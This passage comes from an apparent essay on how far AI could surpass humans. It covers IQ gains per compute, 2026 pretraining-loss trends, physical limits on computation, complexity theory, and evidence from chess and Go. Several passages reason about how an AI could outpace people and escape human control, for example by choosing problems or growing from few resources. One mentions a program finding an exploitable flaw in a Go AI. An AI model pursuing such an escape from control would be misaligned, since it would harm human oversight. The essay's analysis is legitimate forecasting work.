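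This is a reasonable defence of the logarithm, but not of the 50 points. If designers had chosen questions closer in difficulty, models might have gone from 10% to 90% in half an order of magnitude. The same calculation would then have given 100 points for the same models and people.

#### IQ 300 to 500

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 such increases. The author therefore doubted that AI would come close to an IQ of 1,000 within a few years, and forecast AIs with IQs of 300 to 500 by the early 2030s. A score that high can't be a rank among people, so "IQ 300" here means roughly what an AI of average human ability would become with 10,000 times as much effective compute.

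The forecast depends heavily on the conversion. An AI that starts at 125 in 2026 would reach 300 in about 2030 if it gained 50 points a year, or in about 2036 if it gained 17 or 18. The author also expected progress to slow above human level in subjects where good training data is scarce, since people can't write examples of thinking much better than their own. AIs would probably reach the highest levels first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers.

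We still can't say whether an AI with an IQ of 300 would be further above us than we are above chimpanzees. It would be 200 points above the average person, but nobody has found a way to place a chimpanzee on the IQ scale.

#### Differences, not ratios

Slow growth in IQ didn't make the author less worried about losing control. The author argued that the outcome of a contest depends on the difference between the players' IQs, not their ratio. Suppose one player is 100 points ahead of another, and they face a problem whose difficulty is halfway between their levels. On the curves described above, the weaker player will solve it about 1% of the time and the stronger about 99%. If the stronger player can choose the problems, they will choose ones like that.

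One thought experiment has ten players with IQs of 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000, each of whom reliably beats the one before. An AI that started level with humans and gained 50 points a year would complete the first step, the one that matters for human control, in two years. So even if returns were as poor as Ord describes, with each step requiring a hundred times more computing power than the last, people could still lose control early on.

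This assumes that the contest, unlike noughts and crosses, has room for a better player to win.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The LessWrong forecast assumed that effective compute would keep growing about tenfold a year. It seems to have grown faster than that recently, judging by figures OpenAI published in November 2026, which give the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

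GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 looks small in terms of probability, since it raises the typical probability given to the correct next token from 37% to 47%. The later model also had far more reinforcement learning, so its results can't be credited to better prediction alone.

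Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but the scaling law doesn't show what they would be.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

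GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from nearly three years earlier. So Ord was right that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI, but the stall ended within months after he said this.

#### What this does to forecasts of slow gains

Forecasts of slow gains assume that each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, and that effective compute grows by about the same factor every year. If both are true, ability rises at a steady rate. OpenAI's figures don't contradict the first assumption, but they make the second look doubtful.

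Going from a loss of 0.76 to the middle of the range where OpenAI expects new abilities would take about three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new rate.

We can only roughly estimate the new rate in terms of effective compute, because OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training computation. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, and Greenblatt estimates that this took 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If later reductions of the same size required the same increase, a fall of 0.156 a year would correspond to two to three orders of magnitude a year. If each order of magnitude adds 50 IQ points, AI would gain 100 to 150 points a year, and an AI at 125 in mid-2026 would reach 300 by early 2028 at the latest. At Greenblatt's 18 points per order of magnitude, it would reach 300 between 2029 and 2031.

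These dates assume that the new rate will last, but a few models from a single year aren't enough to establish that. The flat stretch before 2026 may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Ord is concerned that this explains the shape of the graph, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress if OpenAI didn't correct for it.

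#### Catching up or speeding up

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, gives a more ordinary explanation for the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. It also had far more computing power than it had been using for pretraining, so it could scale up several times quickly. If that is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has caught up.

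Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different test data, so we can't compare the rates directly.

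Two broader measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, showed no matching jump when OpenAI's loss changed direction. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra thinking time, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on Epoch's index with almost no change in loss.

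*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimated how much progress loss doesn't capture. Among models that anyone can download, those with equal loss still improved on Epoch's index over time, about half as fast as the best downloadable models did overall. So we shouldn't expect a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls to mean a sevenfold change in how fast ability grows.

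There is evidence of a smaller acceleration in ability itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress in November 2026 was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research and saw no strong diminishing returns so far.

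In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help caused the speed-up. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same boost later. Epoch AI also found that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. It found no speed-up on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies hadn't focused their training on.

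A single boost would make ability rise along a steeper straight line, whereas AI that keeps speeding up its own development would make the line curve upwards. Greenblatt's six orders of magnitude in a year require something like that upward curve. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's findings that AI will probably take over AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would already have stopped any acceleration, but the shortage could still become a problem later.

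Benchmark scores may also overstate how much useful ability the extra computation has added. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those AI actually completed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Task lengths on benchmarks had been growing about 7.6-fold a year, so internal use lagged the forecasts by less than two years. But between June and October 2026, task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast, so the lag was getting longer.

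## Calculations of how much room physics and computer science leave

Past training runs show how much extra computing power has improved AI so far, but not how much more computing power is possible. By a rough estimate from physics, a computer running on the whole output of the sun could do something like 10^30 times as many calculations per second as a human brain. It is much harder to estimate how much more capable this would make an AI, and one argument from computer science is that the gain would be very small.

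### Neurons and electronics

Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, in a passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table covers four of them, counting signal speed and size as one, as Bostrom does. The figures for brains, signal speed and size are Bostrom's. The clock speed is that of the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, and the memory and copying figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for its current Rubin chip.

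| | Brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | Up to 200 times a second | 1.83 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second |
| Largest volume a signal can cross and recross in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 m³ | 6.1 × 10^17 m³, a dwarf planet |
| Long-term memory | A billion bits, on one estimate | 2.3 trillion bits on one chip |
| Copying | Impossible | A second or two for a chip's whole memory |

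The switching speeds people quote most often don't measure how fast an AI thinks. Neural networks work mainly by multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). On the A100, a chip from 2020, one multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 if the chip is to work efficiently, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A neuron firing 200 times a second fires once every 5,000 microseconds. If one matrix multiplication does the work of one round of firing, the machine's speed advantage falls from about ten million times to between 50 and 1,100 times. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed a thousand transistor operations for each neural firing, but the A100 takes between 6,000 and 140,000 clock cycles per multiplication.

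There is also a trade-off between size and speed, because signals take longer to cross a larger computer. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 chip. Signals would take as long to cross a computer the size of a dwarf planet as they take to cross a large brain. For signals to cross a million times faster than that, the computer would have to be about a metre across.

The memory estimate for the brain is probably too low. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each stored a single bit, matching the brain's memory would take more than 40 Rubin chips, which is still a tiny part of a data centre.

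Copies would be quick to make and could also pool their memories. Bostrom points out that each of a billion copies could know everything that any of them had learned in the previous hour.

### The least energy a bit can cost

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

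where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules.

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and nobody can tell which from the output. The second law of thermodynamics requires the chip to give off some heat when it loses this information.

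*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy needed to switch a transistor at about 10^−17 joules, or about 3,500 times the limit. The gap is wider for a whole arithmetic operation, which involves many transistors and the wires between them. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers. On that assumption, a perfect chip could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips does about 7 × 10^12 per joule, so today's hardware is between six and seven orders of magnitude from the limit.

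Chips of the present kind can't get most of the way to the limit. At the limit, random heat would keep flipping bits, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times as much energy. Charging the wires takes even more. They concluded that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, and they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times in a summary of the work.

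There may be a way around Landauer's limit, because it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to work backwards from every result. When adding two numbers, for example, it could keep one of them along with the sum, so that it could recover the other. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls reversible computing the only way to get past the limit. But a reversible computer has to run slowly to save energy, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

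A common estimate is that a brain does 10^16 calculations a second on about 10 watts, which is over a hundred times as many per joule as the Rubin data centre. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how much calculation a neuron does. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain's wiring, given its layout, sends signals using no more than about ten times the minimum possible energy. If so, a machine with similar wiring and the same power supply might not be far ahead of us.

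But an AI isn't limited to the amount of power a brain uses. The 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as millions of brains and does about 70,000 times as many calculations a second as one brain. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### A computer powered by the sun

The August 2026 LessWrong post that valued each tenfold increase in effective compute at 50 IQ points also discussed where the gains would have to stop. Its author guessed that a computer made from the solar system and using all the sun's power would have about 25 orders of magnitude more capacity than all of today's AI chips together.

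This guess holds up fairly well. The sun puts out 3.83 × 10^26 watts, enough to erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second at room temperature. The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and each H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. The sun could therefore power 24 or 25 orders of magnitude more computation than those chips do, depending on how many bits each operation erases. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* calculates that a computer as cold as deep space could do about two orders more. Its author later added that even this isn't a true maximum, because there are ways round the Landauer limit.

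At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, 25 orders of magnitude are worth 1,250 points, the middle of the post's range of 1,000 to 1,500. Allowing for better algorithms and more exotic hardware, the author estimated that the highest IQ achievable in the solar system is around 2,000.

Getting there from an IQ of 125, roughly where AI models stood in mid-2026, would take 37.5 orders of magnitude. Hardware would supply 25, leaving 12.5 for everything else. The author doubted that better algorithms could supply much more than five, which would put the ceiling at an IQ of about 1,625. Forethought estimates that algorithms could supply 12. A person learns with far less computation than a large model, which suggests room for about five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to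 learn.

The exchange rate matters even more than the size of the computer. The table shows the results for the post's full range, 25 to 100 points, and for Ryan Greenblatt's lower figure of 18.

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Gain from 25 orders of magnitude | Ceiling after 37.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 450 | 800 |
| 25 | 625 | 1,060 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 3,875 |

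All four rows take a rate measured over a few orders of magnitude and extend it over dozens, and they assume that training data keeps up. If developers kept splitting extra computation evenly between larger models and more data, 25 orders of magnitude more computation would need about three trillion times as much data. People haven't written nearly that much, so the AI would have to produce nearly all of it by running experiments or setting itself problems. The computer's owners could also use the capacity to run an enormous number of human-level minds. Together they would be a collective superintelligence, but there might be no individual among them smarter than we are.

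Nobody will build such a computer soon, because lifting the material of Jupiter and the other giant planets out of their gravity would take centuries, even with all the sun's power. Forethought thinks that AI's share of electricity on Earth could grow about a hundredfold and that solar power could multiply the energy available by about 3,000. Together with a 200-fold improvement in conventional chips, this would increase computing power by nearly eight orders of magnitude, or about 390 points at the post's rate. Without the extra solar power, the increase would be a little over four orders of magnitude, or 215 points. Better algorithms would add to both figures.

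### Problems that hardly get easier

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose you have a pile of items and a bag that can carry 20 kilograms, and you want the most valuable load. Three items have eight possible combinations, and each further item doubles the number. If a computer can check every combination of 50 items in an hour, a computer a million times faster can handle only 70 items in that time, because 20 more items multiply the number of combinations by about a million. A computer 25 orders of magnitude faster than the first could handle 133.

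Some methods for solving the bag problem are better than checking every combination. But the problem belongs to a large family called NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Most experts believe no such method exists, although this is unproved. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems will limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. Ramez Naam has suggested that designing a more intelligent mind may itself be a problem of this kind, so that each improvement takes far more work than the last.

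Pebblebed's main example of a dependable barrier is cryptography, which relies on problems that attackers can't solve in a reasonable time. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An AI-generated proof in October had shown that a well-known problem called 3SUM is slightly easier than most experts had assumed. Both results show that a problem can seem hard because nobody has yet found the right approach, though the cryptographic weaknesses aren't evidence that NP-complete problems are easy.

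In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the blogger Gwern accepts the theory but argues that it limits AI little in practice, because real problems rarely demand a perfect answer in the worst possible case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is as hard in theory as filling the bag. Yet people have found the shortest route through one list of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially difficult. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately enough for biologists to use, without solving the general problem.

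People can also often change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. Small improvements can also matter a lot. A delivery company that removes the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes gains a large advantage if its competitors' profit margins are only a few per cent. Similarly, the essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not the ability to solve every hard problem quickly.

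This reply works less well for problems where an approximate answer is useless. Unlike a route that is 0.05% too long, a password with one wrong character is no use at all. A superintelligence that had to guess a long random password by trying every possibility would fail, as we would.

If doubling problems were typical of what intelligence is for, though, humans should be barely more capable than other animals. We have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which in the bag problem would let us consider only one or two more items. Gwern's essay compares us with cats. We have 113 times as many neurons as they do, which would let us consider fewer than seven more items. Yet humans, with their extra neurons, have developed language, farming and spaceflight.

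Physics therefore permits a hardware gap between AI and humans much larger than the one between humans and apes, but the resulting gap in ability depends on how much ability the extra hardware adds. If brain size explained the whole human–ape gap, and every further 3.25-fold increase in size added another gap as large, then 25 orders of magnitude more computation, with half of those orders of magnitude going into a larger model, would add about 24 human–ape gaps. If most of our lead over chimpanzees came from crossing a threshold for language, the same increase in computation might add only the points in the table, and nobody knows how many of those points separate us from a chimpanzee.

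## Evidence from games with a best possible result

A larger or faster mind helps with a task only while there is room for improvement. That room is easiest to estimate in games, because the rules fix the best possible result and AI passed the best humans at many games years ago. The best chess programs are now rated roughly 1,000 points above the top human, and perfect play is probably only a few hundred points above the programs.

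### Solved games

Solving a game means working out the result when both sides play perfectly, and finding a strategy that guarantees at least that result. Noughts and crosses is a draw, and a child can learn the strategy. Checkers is much harder, with about 500 billion billion possible positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that it is a draw too. Even a superintelligence could not beat their program, Chinook, which now never loses.

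The best human checkers player was already close to the best possible result. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost fewer than ten serious games in 45 years. A perfect player would have calculated far better than Tinsley, but would probably have drawn nearly every game against him.

Poker involves luck and hidden cards, so even a perfect player loses many hands. In 2015 another Alberta team essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. If the larger of the two compulsory opening bets is £1, the best possible opponent would win less than £1 from their program over 1,000 hands, on average. A player who folded every hand would lose about £750 over the same 1,000 hands.

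Extra intelligence is therefore almost no help against these programs, but it could still help against people. The poker program plays so that nobody can exploit it, which doesn't always win the most money. A player who noticed that a novice folded too often could bluff more and win more of the novice's money than the program would.

### How Elo ratings work

Nobody has solved chess, so its ceiling has to be estimated from ratings. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook on game-playing AI, gives the formula behind the Elo system, where *Learning to Play* (2026) writes *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the two players' ratings. The first player's expected score is

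*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 800 points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−2)) = 1/1.01, or about 99%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%.

After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant that is often 16 for masters. With a constant of 16, a player rated 800 points above their opponent gains 0.16 points for winning but loses almost 16 for losing.

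The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Elo has no true zero. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, which makes Elo a version of the log-odds scale.

Ratings are also comparable only among players connected by games. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program that taught itself, says that people and programs have played too few official games against each other to link their ratings accurately. Any figure for how far chess programs are ahead of people is therefore rough.

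### The lead over the best humans

Magnus Carlsen was the top-rated human chess player in December 2026, at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The chess program Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 in May on the fast-chess list of CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests such programs. If the two lists used the same scale, Stockfish would be 988 rating points ahead, and Carlsen could expect to score three or four points in 1,000 games, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point.

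Chess engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. In 2020, they estimated that version 11 would match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time, or about seven seconds for every two hours the champion had.

A human beginner has a rating of around 800, about 2,000 points below Carlsen. The AI–human gap in chess is about half as large as that. The AI–human gap can't be compared with the human–ape gap, because no ape has learned to play chess.

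### How strong perfect play would be

The better chess players get, the more often they draw. Fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, according to The Spectator Australia. Engines also draw often. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reported in January 2026 that 2,074 (69%) of 3,000 fast games between Stockfish and Reckless, one of its closest rivals, were draws.

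The main engine championship avoids a long run of draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced openings. Even so, Stockfish beat Reckless only 59–41 in the April 2026 final, a lead of about 63 Elo points (Uski, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). Between engines this strong, the side that starts at a disadvantage almost never wins. When Stefan Pohl tested leading engines in 120,000 games from openings that favour White, White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8% and the rest were draws.

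In correspondence chess, players may use engines freely and think about a move for days. The current world championship final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of the games. All of those games were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Google DeepMind's program played against itself, and White's average score was 51.8% with one second per move and 50.8% with a minute. White's advantage seems to shrink as play improves. If chess is a draw, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake, so its rating can't be far above that of an engine that rarely makes one.

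Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has used this idea to estimate the highest possible rating. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, reasoned that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against some opponent and loses the rest, that opponent scores 99%, so its rating can't be above about 3600. Engines have since been rated above 3600 on their own lists. His course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), apply the same reasoning to engines. He thought it plausible that the best engines, with plenty of time and a little randomness in their choice of moves, could score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, no opponent can be rated more than about 200 points above them. He gave 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

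If a perfect player were rated 200 points above Stockfish's May rating, it would concede about one point to Carlsen in 1,000 games, while Stockfish would concede three or four. Chess engines have therefore already made nearly all of the possible gain against humans, at least when both sides start with the same pieces.

The 25% figure is a conjecture and is hard to test. Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by extrapolating from the size of players' average mistakes to a player who makes none. One version gave about 3190, well below the ratings of existing engines. The engine he used to identify mistakes was only about that strong, and he warned that his data couldn't reliably distinguish players above 3100.

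ChessBase co-founder Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the highest possible chess rating at around 4000, arguing that a player of that strength could steer any game to a draw. But the number means little unless it is tied to a particular rating list. On a September 2026 list for chess with shuffled starting positions, 16 engines are already above 4000 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). A reasonable guess is that perfect play is a few hundred points above today's best engines.

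Two engines that usually draw with each other might also share a weakness that neither exploits. In Go, such a weakness let Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, win 14 of 15 games in 2023 against a program far stronger than any professional. He surrounded groups of stones in a way that the program misjudged, a strategy that another program had found by searching for its weaknesses. Regan's condition about randomness is meant to deal with a similar problem, in which an opponent who can predict an engine's responses exactly steers it towards its mistakes. The condition might not protect an engine that misjudges a whole type of position.

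### Starting without a rook

A handicap match leaves more room to show superior play, because the stronger side starts with fewer pieces and has to make up the difference. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, to play with this handicap. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

Nakamura, one of the two players just behind Carlsen, played three matches against Leela, which started each one without a different piece. He drew when it started without its queen, but those games were bullet chess, in which players have only a minute or two for all their moves. In blitz, which allows a few minutes more, he lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, a larger handicap. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose the last match.

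In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20–14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, even from a position where most players would have expected it to resign.

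People do much better with more time. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela, which started each one without a knight. He led 4–3 with one game left, so he couldn't lose the match (Blass 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

Another slow event, in Jerusalem in November 2025, included 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2166, which is strong for an amateur. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Everyone who beat it played with an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

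Kaufman compared these games with Leela's blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela also started those games without a rook, and it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman concluded that at this handicap, Leela performed about 600 points worse in slow games than in blitz. He estimates that in slow chess, Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2400, and without a knight against one rated about 2600.

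By that estimate, Carlsen would score about 76% in slow games if Leela gave him a knight. So a lead of roughly 1,000 rating points, gained over decades of work on chess engines, is worth less than a knight against the best human when he has time to think. In blitz, it can be worth more than a rook. People facing a more capable opponent do much better when they start with more resources and can take their time.

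Playing well with fewer pieces also requires a different skill from playing perfectly. A perfect player who assumed perfect opposition would consider the game without a rook already lost, and would have no reason to prefer one losing move to another. Leela does better by creating complicated positions in which people make mistakes. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, explains that the best moves matter much less at these odds than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to make its position even worse to get chances to win. If it had only a king left, it couldn't win however well it played, because a lone king can't checkmate.

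In Go, the weaker player can get extra stones at the start. Professionals used to guess that they would need about three or four extra stones against a perfect player. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then one of the strongest players in the world, and won. If the professionals' guess is right, programs had already covered at least about half the distance from the best humans to perfect play.

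### How long AI took to cross the human range

Games also provide evidence about how much people differ in intelligence. If the village idiot and Einstein are almost level in intelligence, as Yudkowsky pictures them, a steadily improving AI should pass both at nearly the same time. Scott Alexander used to find this convincing and thought that Go confirmed it. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, but six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

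He changed his mind after seeing the histories of several games that Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected. As Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* recounts, programs had usually taken decades to go from mediocre human play to the best human play. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time at about 49 years. A 1957 program played at about a beginner's level, although AI Impacts couldn't find the source of that rating. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on an engine list, above any human's rating. Go took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts.

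Alexander considered several explanations. One, from Grace, was that harmful mutations make people differ a lot even though their brains have the same design, much as breaking random parts of a machine makes it work worse. Another was that AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and its average happens to fall in the human range.

He thought the best explanation was that the human range is enormous. He imagined a scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On that scale, most of the distance from a mouse to Einstein lies within the human range. As evidence, he cited a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. This is weak support,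 since brain size predicts only a little of the difference in ability between people.

The chess history doesn't show where chimpanzees belong on such a scale, because no nonhuman animal has a chess rating. If the 1957 rating is right, programs played at the level of a human beginner as soon as they could play a complete game. The scale therefore starts near beginner level, and programs didn't have to pass through a range of animal ability first.

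Practice also accounts for much of the distance between a beginner and a champion. Carlsen was once a beginner, with much the same brain. Alexander suggested something similar with the example of a girl who owns a powerful computer but can use it only to play Minecraft, so she builds a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. A beginner at chess may likewise be using very little of the brain's power. So chess ratings could vary widely even if, as Yudkowsky claims, human brains are nearly identical in design.

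Another problem, raised by one of Alexander's readers, is that we hold contests between people and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds one for adding columns of numbers, because machines passed everybody at that almost immediately. The tasks with a recorded history are therefore likely to be ones where machines moved slowly through the range of human ability.

Recent systems have crossed parts of the human range much faster. AI Impacts estimates that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human Go players within two days of starting training, and AI models' IQ scores have risen quickly.

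These speeds don't necessarily mean the range is narrower than Alexander thought. Computing power roughly doubled every two years between 1957 and 2006, so chess programs got about 25 doublings from hardware, a factor of more than 20 million. Effective compute was recently growing about tenfold a year, which would multiply it by 20 million in a little over seven years. At the recent rate of 15 to 20 IQ points a year, an AI would take six to eight years to go from 70 to 195, about the top of the human range. These two estimates are so close partly by luck, but they show how a range that took chess programs half a century to cross could now take less than a decade.

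Alexander had hoped that AI would take a long time to cross the human range in scientific planning and political skill, as it had in chess, but faster growth in computing power makes that less likely. More worryingly, he noticed that under his explanation, if evolution took humans so far beyond chimpanzees so quickly, greater intelligence may be easy to get by adding more of the same ingredients. The AI–human gap could then become very large.

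### What carries over to open-ended work

Chess has a fixed set of pieces, but an engineer can invent a new material and then build machines that were impossible without it. Skill in such work includes creating new options. An estimate like Regan's needs a fixed set of moves and opponents, so there is no obvious way to make one for chemistry or business, and the best possible performance in those fields may be far above anything we could recognise.

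Medical research has no fixed maximum score either. A brilliant win at chess counts for one point, the same as a dull one, but one vaccine can prevent twice as many deaths as another. If an AI were as far above the best medical researchers as Stockfish is above Carlsen, it might discover a few more drugs or thousands more, and we couldn't tell which from a lead of 1,000 Elo points.

Some ordinary work is more like checkers, in that there is a limit to how well it can be done. A superintelligent bus driver would have to wait at the same red lights as a human one, and a superintelligent bookkeeper couldn't improve on a correct set of accounts. An AI might do such jobs faster or more cheaply, but it could hardly improve the quality of the result.

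A program that plays against itself also gets a clear result from every game, and can play millions of games in a few days. A new drug takes years to test, and the results can be ambiguous. So AI could stay far below the ceiling in medicine for longer than it did in chess, even if that ceiling is much higher.

Handicaps may also protect the weaker side less outside games. A chess engine that starts without a rook gets no new pieces unless it gets a pawn all the way across the board. An AI that starts with little money or computing power could earn more and use it to expand, so its human opponents might have a large advantage only at the beginning.

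## Evidence from forecasting and persuasion

The best chess programs passed the best humans long before they came near perfect play. AI may have less room to outdo humans at forecasting world events and persuading people. Two prominent sceptics predicted in 2025 that humans are already close to the limit in both. AI has since matched the best human forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. It has beaten ordinary people at persuasion in experiments, though nobody has tested exactly what the sceptics predicted.

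### The two predictions

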